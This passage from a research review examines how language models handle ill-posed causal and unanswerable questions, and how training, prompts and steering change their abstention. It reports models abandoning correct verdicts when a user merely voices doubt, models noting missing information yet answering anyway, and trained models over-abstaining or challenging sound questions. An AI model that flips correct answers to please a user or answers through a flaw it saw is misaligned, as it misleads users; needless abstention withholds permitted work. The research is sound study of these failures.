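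The general finding still holds after this correction. A model can find the fault in a question and still give the answer that the fault rules out, which fits what Kimi K2.6 did with the irrigation subsidy. An evaluator who reads only final answers would miss that the model found the fault, and one who searches the reasoning for a mention of the fault would give the model too much credit.

#### Changing a verdict under pressure

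Models can also change correct verdicts when a user expresses doubt. In 304 of the T³ cases, the models judged whether reasoning about an intervention was valid or flawed. Chang then told them that their answer might be wrong and asked them to think again, whether or not the answer was correct.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7 to 27.3 per cent. The model abandoned three quarters of its correct answers and all of its roughly ten wrong ones. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 98.0 to 61.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell only from 87.8 to 84.5 per cent, as the model abandoned 13 per cent of its correct answers and corrected 65 per cent of its wrong ones.

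GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.8 to 87.2 per cent after the challenge because it changed every wrong answer and only a fifth of the right ones. Judged by final score alone, it would seem the best causal reasoner of the five, although it had the lowest accuracy before the challenge.

These cases allowed only two answers, so they don't measure whether a model would stand by an abstention. Tests of ill-posed questions could measure this by asking "Are you sure?" after a model says a question has no answer, and checking whether it then gives a number.

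### Impossible evidence

None of these tests isolates evidence with probability zero. CausalDS generates its data from the causal model behind each story, so the data describe things that can happen. The ill-posed stories in T³ omit facts but don't contradict themselves. The figures so far therefore don't measure how often a language model would notice that a dark lamp with its switch on is impossible in the lamp model.

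A medical study from January 2026 comes closest to testing an impossible premise. It presents absurd treatments, such as a toaster, with evidence supporting them. General knowledge makes the toaster premise absurd, whereas a rule in the question makes the lamp evidence impossible. A model could therefore object to the toaster without comparing statements in the text. It could also accept the evidence for the sake of argument, as readers do with any hypothetical question, and still be good at finding contradictions.

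To be a case of impossible evidence, the toaster example would have to state that the treatment never changes anyone's outcome, and then report a patient whose outcome it did change.

Leban and colleagues describe another test, CauGym, in which the correct reply to some questions is that a necessary condition is missing. That reply would be correct for the lamp question if the text left out the battery's probability. It would be wrong for a question about a dark lamp with its switch on, because the text gives enough information to show that this cannot happen.

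Results for non-identifiable effects are a poor basis for predicting how models would handle impossible evidence. Success varied from 65 to 92 per cent between instruments and negative controls, even though both sets of questions were non-identifiable and on the same exam. Models might find the lamp contradiction easier to detect, since this only requires comparing one observation with one rule. But they might also overlook it more easily, because nothing in the question resembles a standard textbook problem about missing data.

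Training on identifiability might not transfer to ill-posed questions either. A model that learns to judge queries from the causal graph alone would miss the same problem the IDC* algorithm misses, because the lamp's graph doesn't show that the switch always lights the lamp. The model might call the lamp question non-identifiable, which would count as an abstention but give the user the wrong reason.

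Several models tested in CausalDS estimated effects that they might have recognised as non-identifiable if asked directly. An evaluator should therefore ask separately what would have happened to the lamp and whether the evidence is possible. Results also varied between runs, which is a reason to ask each question several times.

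## Why models answer anyway, and what changes it

On CausalDS, Claude Opus 4.8 usually recognised a non-identifiable effect when asked about identifiability, but gave a number when asked to estimate the effect. Training that rewards only answers could cause this, and so could the wording of the request. Other models may not detect the flaw in the question. Researchers have tested all three explanations, mostly with questions that leave out a fact or assume something false. None of the studies cited here uses evidence that is impossible under a stated causal model.

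### Training that rewards answers

Developers train reasoning models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, often by rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, on questions they should have declined to answer. They also did worse on unanswerable maths and science questions, even though the training improves accuracy in those subjects.

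More reasoning didn't help models abstain. As s1.1, one of the two models, got more room to reason, its accuracy rose, but its abstention rate stayed level on one set of unanswerable maths problems and fell on another. Size made almost no difference either, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Published versions of the Tülu 3 models from each stage of training give a clue about the cause. On most kinds of unanswerable question, abstention improved while the models learned from example replies and from preferences between replies, then got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This fits the argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, perhaps because the example replies included few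 such questions.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer ones. It compared reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families and gave them a warning that a question might lack information. The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary models were better at abstaining. This effect came from four of the six pairs.

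The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the analysis. That comparison favours the people because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

Larger commercial models also miss many unanswerable problems. Pan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 abstained on 62 to 68 per cent of maths word problems that lacked a necessary fact, and never abstained on answerable ones. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 unanswerable problems, so the differences between the three models mean little.

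Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some replies, can also increase abstention if the training includes unanswerable questions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, trained two reasoning models on problems with missing premises. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate on such problems rose from 21.1 to 63.6 per cent, and a smaller DeepSeek model's rose from 18.6 to 52.7 per cent. The fall in abstention on AbstentionBench is therefore probably due to which replies were rewarded, rather than an unavoidable effect of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect abstention on CausalDS is further evidence that models can reason well and still abstain.

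### Requests for advice

A model may also leave out a warning because the user asked for something else. Okumura tested this with six invented business findings that show a correlation but don't establish a cause. In one, labour costs are 15 per cent lower at firms that have adopted AI, but those firms may differ from the others in size or industry.

Each finding came in two versions, each with a different request. The academic version asked the model to examine the data logically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the practical version asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. Four models answered each version of each finding ten times, giving 480 replies. A reply passed if it named a specific obstacle to a causal conclusion.

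In a second experiment, the models answered the practical version again and then received the follow-up "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

| Model | Academic request | Practical request | Practical request, after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
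| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

Nearly all the passes under the practical request came from a single finding, where the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five requests, the user assumed a course of action, for example by asking how to present a proposal effectively. Only 1 of the 200 replies to those five requests passed.

The models could name the obstacles, since they did so when asked. But the academic request and the follow-up both ask for causal analysis, so the experiment partly measures whether models do what the user asks. Okumura suggests that training for helpfulness suppresses the warnings. Testing that would require comparing versions of a model with and without such training.

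None of the six findings justifies a causal conclusion, so a model that warned about hidden causes in every reply would score 100 per cent. Adding findings from well-run randomised trials would show how often the models warn unnecessarily. Similarly, an evaluator could present the undefined lamp question and its answerable twin once as an exercise and once as a message from a manager who needs a figure for a report.

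### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning of models that still gave definite final answers. In the models Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the reasoning.

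Gu and colleagues measured how often models identify that information is missing but answer anyway. They used a judge model to check whether the reasoning identified the missing information and, separately, whether the final reply abstained. After training, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking identified the problem in 77.8 per cent of cases but abstained in only 63.6 per cent. So in at least 14.2 per cent of cases, it identified the problem and still gave an answer. For the DeepSeek model, the figure was at least 12 per cent.

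Qwen also failed to identify the problem in 22.2 per cent of cases, so this was probably the larger source of error. Before the training, it abstained so rarely that failing to act on the problems it noticed could have mattered more.

### Confidence in an answer is a different signal

A common method is to have a model abstain when its measured confidence in its answer falls below a set minimum. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this method on unanswerable questions, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

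Wagner sorted questions into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those with no answer, then tested whether simple classifiers could identify the unanswerable ones. One classifier used the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Another used the model's hidden state, the internal numbers it had computed by the end of the question, before it began to answer.

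Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random answerable question and a random unanswerable one in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence classifier scored 0.54 to 0.67 and the hidden-state classifier 0.97 to 0.99. Confidence did better, at 0.64 to 0.84, when the task was to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model could therefore answer "0.2" with equal confidence to the ordinary lamp question and the undefined one.

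The scores near 0.99 exaggerate how much can be learned from the hidden states. The unanswerable questions in that dataset are often philosophical, and a classifier using only the question's words, with no language model, scored 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. On these, the words alone scored 0.59, confidence scored 0.50 to 0.58, and the hidden states scored 0.69 to 0.73. Asking the models directly whether a question's assumptions were sound scored at most 0.67.

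So the hidden states contain some information that the models don't use well, but much less than the first test suggested. The lamp contradiction might be harder to find in the hidden states. A false assumption about the world may conflict with information the model already contains, but the lamp evidence conflicts with a rule in the question, so the model may have to reason before any signal appears.

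#### Changing the internal signal

Information that a classifier finds in a model may not influence the model's replies. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) tested for influence by altering the model's internal numbers while it was running.

They started with matched pairs of questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" makes it clear. Other pairs replace a real novel with an invented one, about which the model can have no information. For each type, the researchers averaged the model's internal numbers over 64 questions that call for abstention and over their 64 answerable counterparts, then subtracted the answerable average from the unanswerable one. The difference is called an "abstention direction".

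Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made it abstain less. Random changes had no such effect. In one example, the model originally gave a date for an unspecified bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction added, the model noted in its reasoning that there were several such bills and asked which one the user meant.

Adding the direction also increased abstention on answerable questions, so at least part of the effect is a lower threshold for abstaining, which doesn't require better recognition of faulty questions.

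The directions for ambiguity and for missing knowledge overlapped only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16. Random directions across 2,560 internal numbers usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce. But it gives little reason to expect a correction for one kind of unanswerable question to work fully for another.

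The ambiguous questions were also harder to distinguish from their matched counterparts in the model's internal representations than the questions about fictional things were. Itai and colleagues suggest that a missing qualifier produces a weaker internal signal than an unfamiliar name. Matched lamp questions, which differ only in whether the lamp was on, could be difficult for the same reason.

### Instructions that allow abstention

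The easiest remedy is to tell the model when it shouldn't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote standing instructions that describe such situations, and these increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. But they doubt that instructions can fix the underlying weakness.

Wagner's results show that telling a model to point out false assumptions can lead it to challenge sound questions too. Without special instructions, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions in 120 of the Reddit questions. With the instruction, it challenged 74 per cent of them, but also 57 per cent of sound questions. Qwen2.5-7B challenged sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones.

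Results improved when the hidden-state classifier chose which 35 per cent of questions came with the instruction. The sensitivity measure d′ makes the difference clear:

| Model and policy | Faulty questions challenged | Sound questions challenged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction on every question | 74% | 57% | 0.47 |
| Llama, classifier chooses | 42% | 14% | 0.88 |
| Qwen, instruction on every question | 76% | 78% | −0.07 |
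| Qwen, classifier chooses | 41% | 16% | 0.77 |

On these figures, the precision of Llama's challenges rises from 56 to 75 per cent, a useful gain but smaller than the rough tripling Wagner describes. However, the model now misses more than half of the faulty questions. Challenging a question also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. An automatic check confirmed only 53 per cent of Llama's explicit challenges as correct, though it may have missed some valid ones.

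These are small models, and a larger one might follow the same instruction more selectively. Anyone who adds such an instruction should still test it on answerable questions.

### Rewards for abstaining

Developers can also change the model itself. Fine-tuning, for example, improved a small model's judgements of identifiability on UniCo. The methods below all use reinforcement learning but differ in which abstentions they reward.

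#### Judging the question first

Gu and colleagues' remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If it decides that the question is unanswerable, it must stop reasoning and abstain. The main part of the reward is:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Missing information | not possible | 0 | 1 |

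Under this reward, difficulty alone does not justify abstaining. Suppose a model has no chance of answering a question correctly and assigns a 60 per cent probability to the question being answerable. Answering scores 0, while abstaining scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 on average. When a model has no chance of answering correctly, abstaining has a higher expected score only if the question is more likely to be unanswerable than answerable.

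After this training, the models abstained in nearly 100 per cent of the cases where they had detected missing information, but that doesn't mean they detected every faulty question. Deciding first whether to answer might also be a disadvantage when a contradiction emerges only after several steps. For example, a question might say that a switch is on and a blind is closed, when only working through a chain of rules shows that both can't be true.

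#### Stopping once the fault is found

Tsvilodub and colleagues reward models for reasoning efficiently. Their reward, called SURE, is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here n is the number of sentences in the reasoning and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Suppose a model finds the gap in sentence 5, writes 15 more sentences and then correctly abstains. Its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 15/20 = 0.625. If it had stopped after sentence 6, the reward would have been about 0.92.

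A model could also get a higher reward by delaying its first mention of the gap, but the four trained models instead shortened their reasoning, by 44 per cent on average.

SURE raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points, according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 14.7 per cent), and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. Rewarding only correct replies also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, so SURE's main advantage is shorter reasoning. Penalising length alone lowered accuracy by 9 points.

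Because accuracy doesn't separate mistakes from abstentions, these figures don't reveal how much false abstention increased.

#### Partial credit for giving up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes GracefulRL, a training method that gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c, a value between 0 and 1, for abstaining. Raising c makes the model more cautious, as does raising the confidence threshold in the penalty rule for tests.

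Ordinary reinforcement learning can go badly wrong with this reward. With c set to 0.4, a small Qwen model learned to abstain on every training problem. Once almost every attempt is an abstention, almost every attempt earns the same reward, so the training has little to compare and hardly changes the model. GracefulRL avoids this by maximising a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

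If the model always abstains, P(correct) approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit. A slight increase in P(correct) then improves the total a lot, which pushes the model back towards solving problems.

On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of replies, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 points. That is a large gain in reliability, but at least 73 per cent of the cautious model's replies must have been abstentions, all of them false because every AIME problem has an answer.

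The same model also abstained more readily on AbstentionBench, although its training problems were all mathematical. Its average F1 rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size. This is only weak evidence that it recognises faulty questions, since a model that always abstains would score 0.67 when half of the questions are unanswerable.

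#### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty

TIAR, a method from Pan and colleagues, adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the model's other attempts at the same question. Each abstention gets an adjustment of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of correct answers among the attempts that gave an answer. Suppose that out of eight attempts, one is right, five are wrong and two abstain. Then p is 1/6, and the adjustment is about +0.67. If five were right and one wrong, it would be about −0.67.

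With Llama-3.1-8B, TIAR had a higher F1 than the same training without the adjustment on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets. If neither method were better, TIAR would score higher on at least 17 subsets about 36 per cent of the time by chance. The result also comes from a single training run.

On maths problems with missing facts, which are the closest match to a non-identifiable query, the adjustment lowered Llama's abstention rate from 65.5 to 63.8 per cent. Qwen3-8B's rate barely changed, from 97.5 to 97.6 per cent, while its precision rose from 88.8 to 90.7 per cent. The adjustment seems to have slightly reduced Qwen's false abstentions, but it did little to improve recognition of missing facts.

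### Training models to give every consistent answer

A model could answer each repaired version of a contradictory question instead of just abstaining. In *FlowEdit*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to do this for maths problems with conflicting conditions. The correct reply lists every largest set of conditions that has no contradictions and leads to a single answer, and gives the answer for each set.

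In the lamp question, the rule that the switch always lights the lamp conflicts with the observations that the switch was on and the lamp was dark. Dropping the observation that the lamp was dark gives 0.2, and dropping the observation that the switch was on gives 0. Dropping the rule leaves no single answer, so that version doesn't count. The target reply would therefore be 0.2 and 0, each with the assumption behind it.

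The training adds two goals to ordinary practice on examples. The model's internal state for each set of assumptions should contain the information needed to answer under those assumptions, and the states for different sets should overlap as little as possible. The trained model beat the best proprietary model by 68 per cent on a measure that requires a response to include every correct answer and no others.

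With a sentence naming the conflict in front of it, such a list would be the fullest reply to the lamp question.

### Using code to detect impossible evidence

A language model that can run programs may not have to spot the contradiction by itself. The following program goes through the lamp's four background states and calculates the answer to the undefined question:

```
# switch, battery, probability
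states = [(1, 1, 0.1), (1, 0, 0.4), (0, 1, 0.1), (0, 0, 0.4)]

p_evidence = 0
p_both = 0
for switch, battery, p in states:
    lamp = switch or battery
    if switch == 1 and lamp == 0:    # the evidence
        p_evidence += p
        if battery == 1:             # lit with the switch set to off
            p_both += p

answer = p_both / p_evidence         # 0 / 0
```

No state matches the evidence, so both totals stay at zero. In Python, the last line stops the program with a division-by-zero error. Changing the evidence to `lamp == 1` gives 0.2 for the answerable twin.

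Programmers often guard against such errors, and either of these common replacements for the last line would hide the problem:

```
answer = p_both / p_evidence if p_evidence > 0 else 0
answer = p_both / max(p_evidence, 0.000001)
```

Both return 0, which looks like a finding that the lamp would certainly have been dark. A safer program checks for the problem and reports it:

```
if p_evidence == 0:
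    answer = "undefined: the evidence is impossible"
```

Random simulation has the same weakness. A program that generates thousands of lamps and keeps only those that match the evidence ends up with an empty sample. Averaging an empty sample may give an error, "NaN" or a default value, depending on the software.

Rounding can also hide an impossibility. A program might find the probability of the impossible combination of switch and lamp by subtracting the probabilities of the three possible ones from 1, instead of adding up the matching states. Computers store most decimals only approximately, so 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.1 comes out as about −0.00000000000000003 instead of 0, and the program can divide by it without an error. Using exact fractions avoids this.

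A division error can also come from a mistake in the program, so a language model that treats every such error as proof of an undefined query can wrongly abstain. If the program sets the switch to off before it checks the evidence, no state will have the switch on, and even the answerable question will end in 0/0. The program must apply the evidence to the original model before it carries out the intervention.

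Running code helps less with non-identifiable queries. A program that compares treated and untreated cases returns a number even when a hidden common cause makes that number misleading. The models in CausalDS could write and run programs, but many still reported estimates of effects that the data could not determine.

None of the studies cited here tests whether running code helps language models detect impossible evidence. An evaluator could give models the same matched pairs with and without a code tool, and save the programs along with the final replies. The programs would show whether a wrong number came from a default value or from a model that received the division error and answered anyway.
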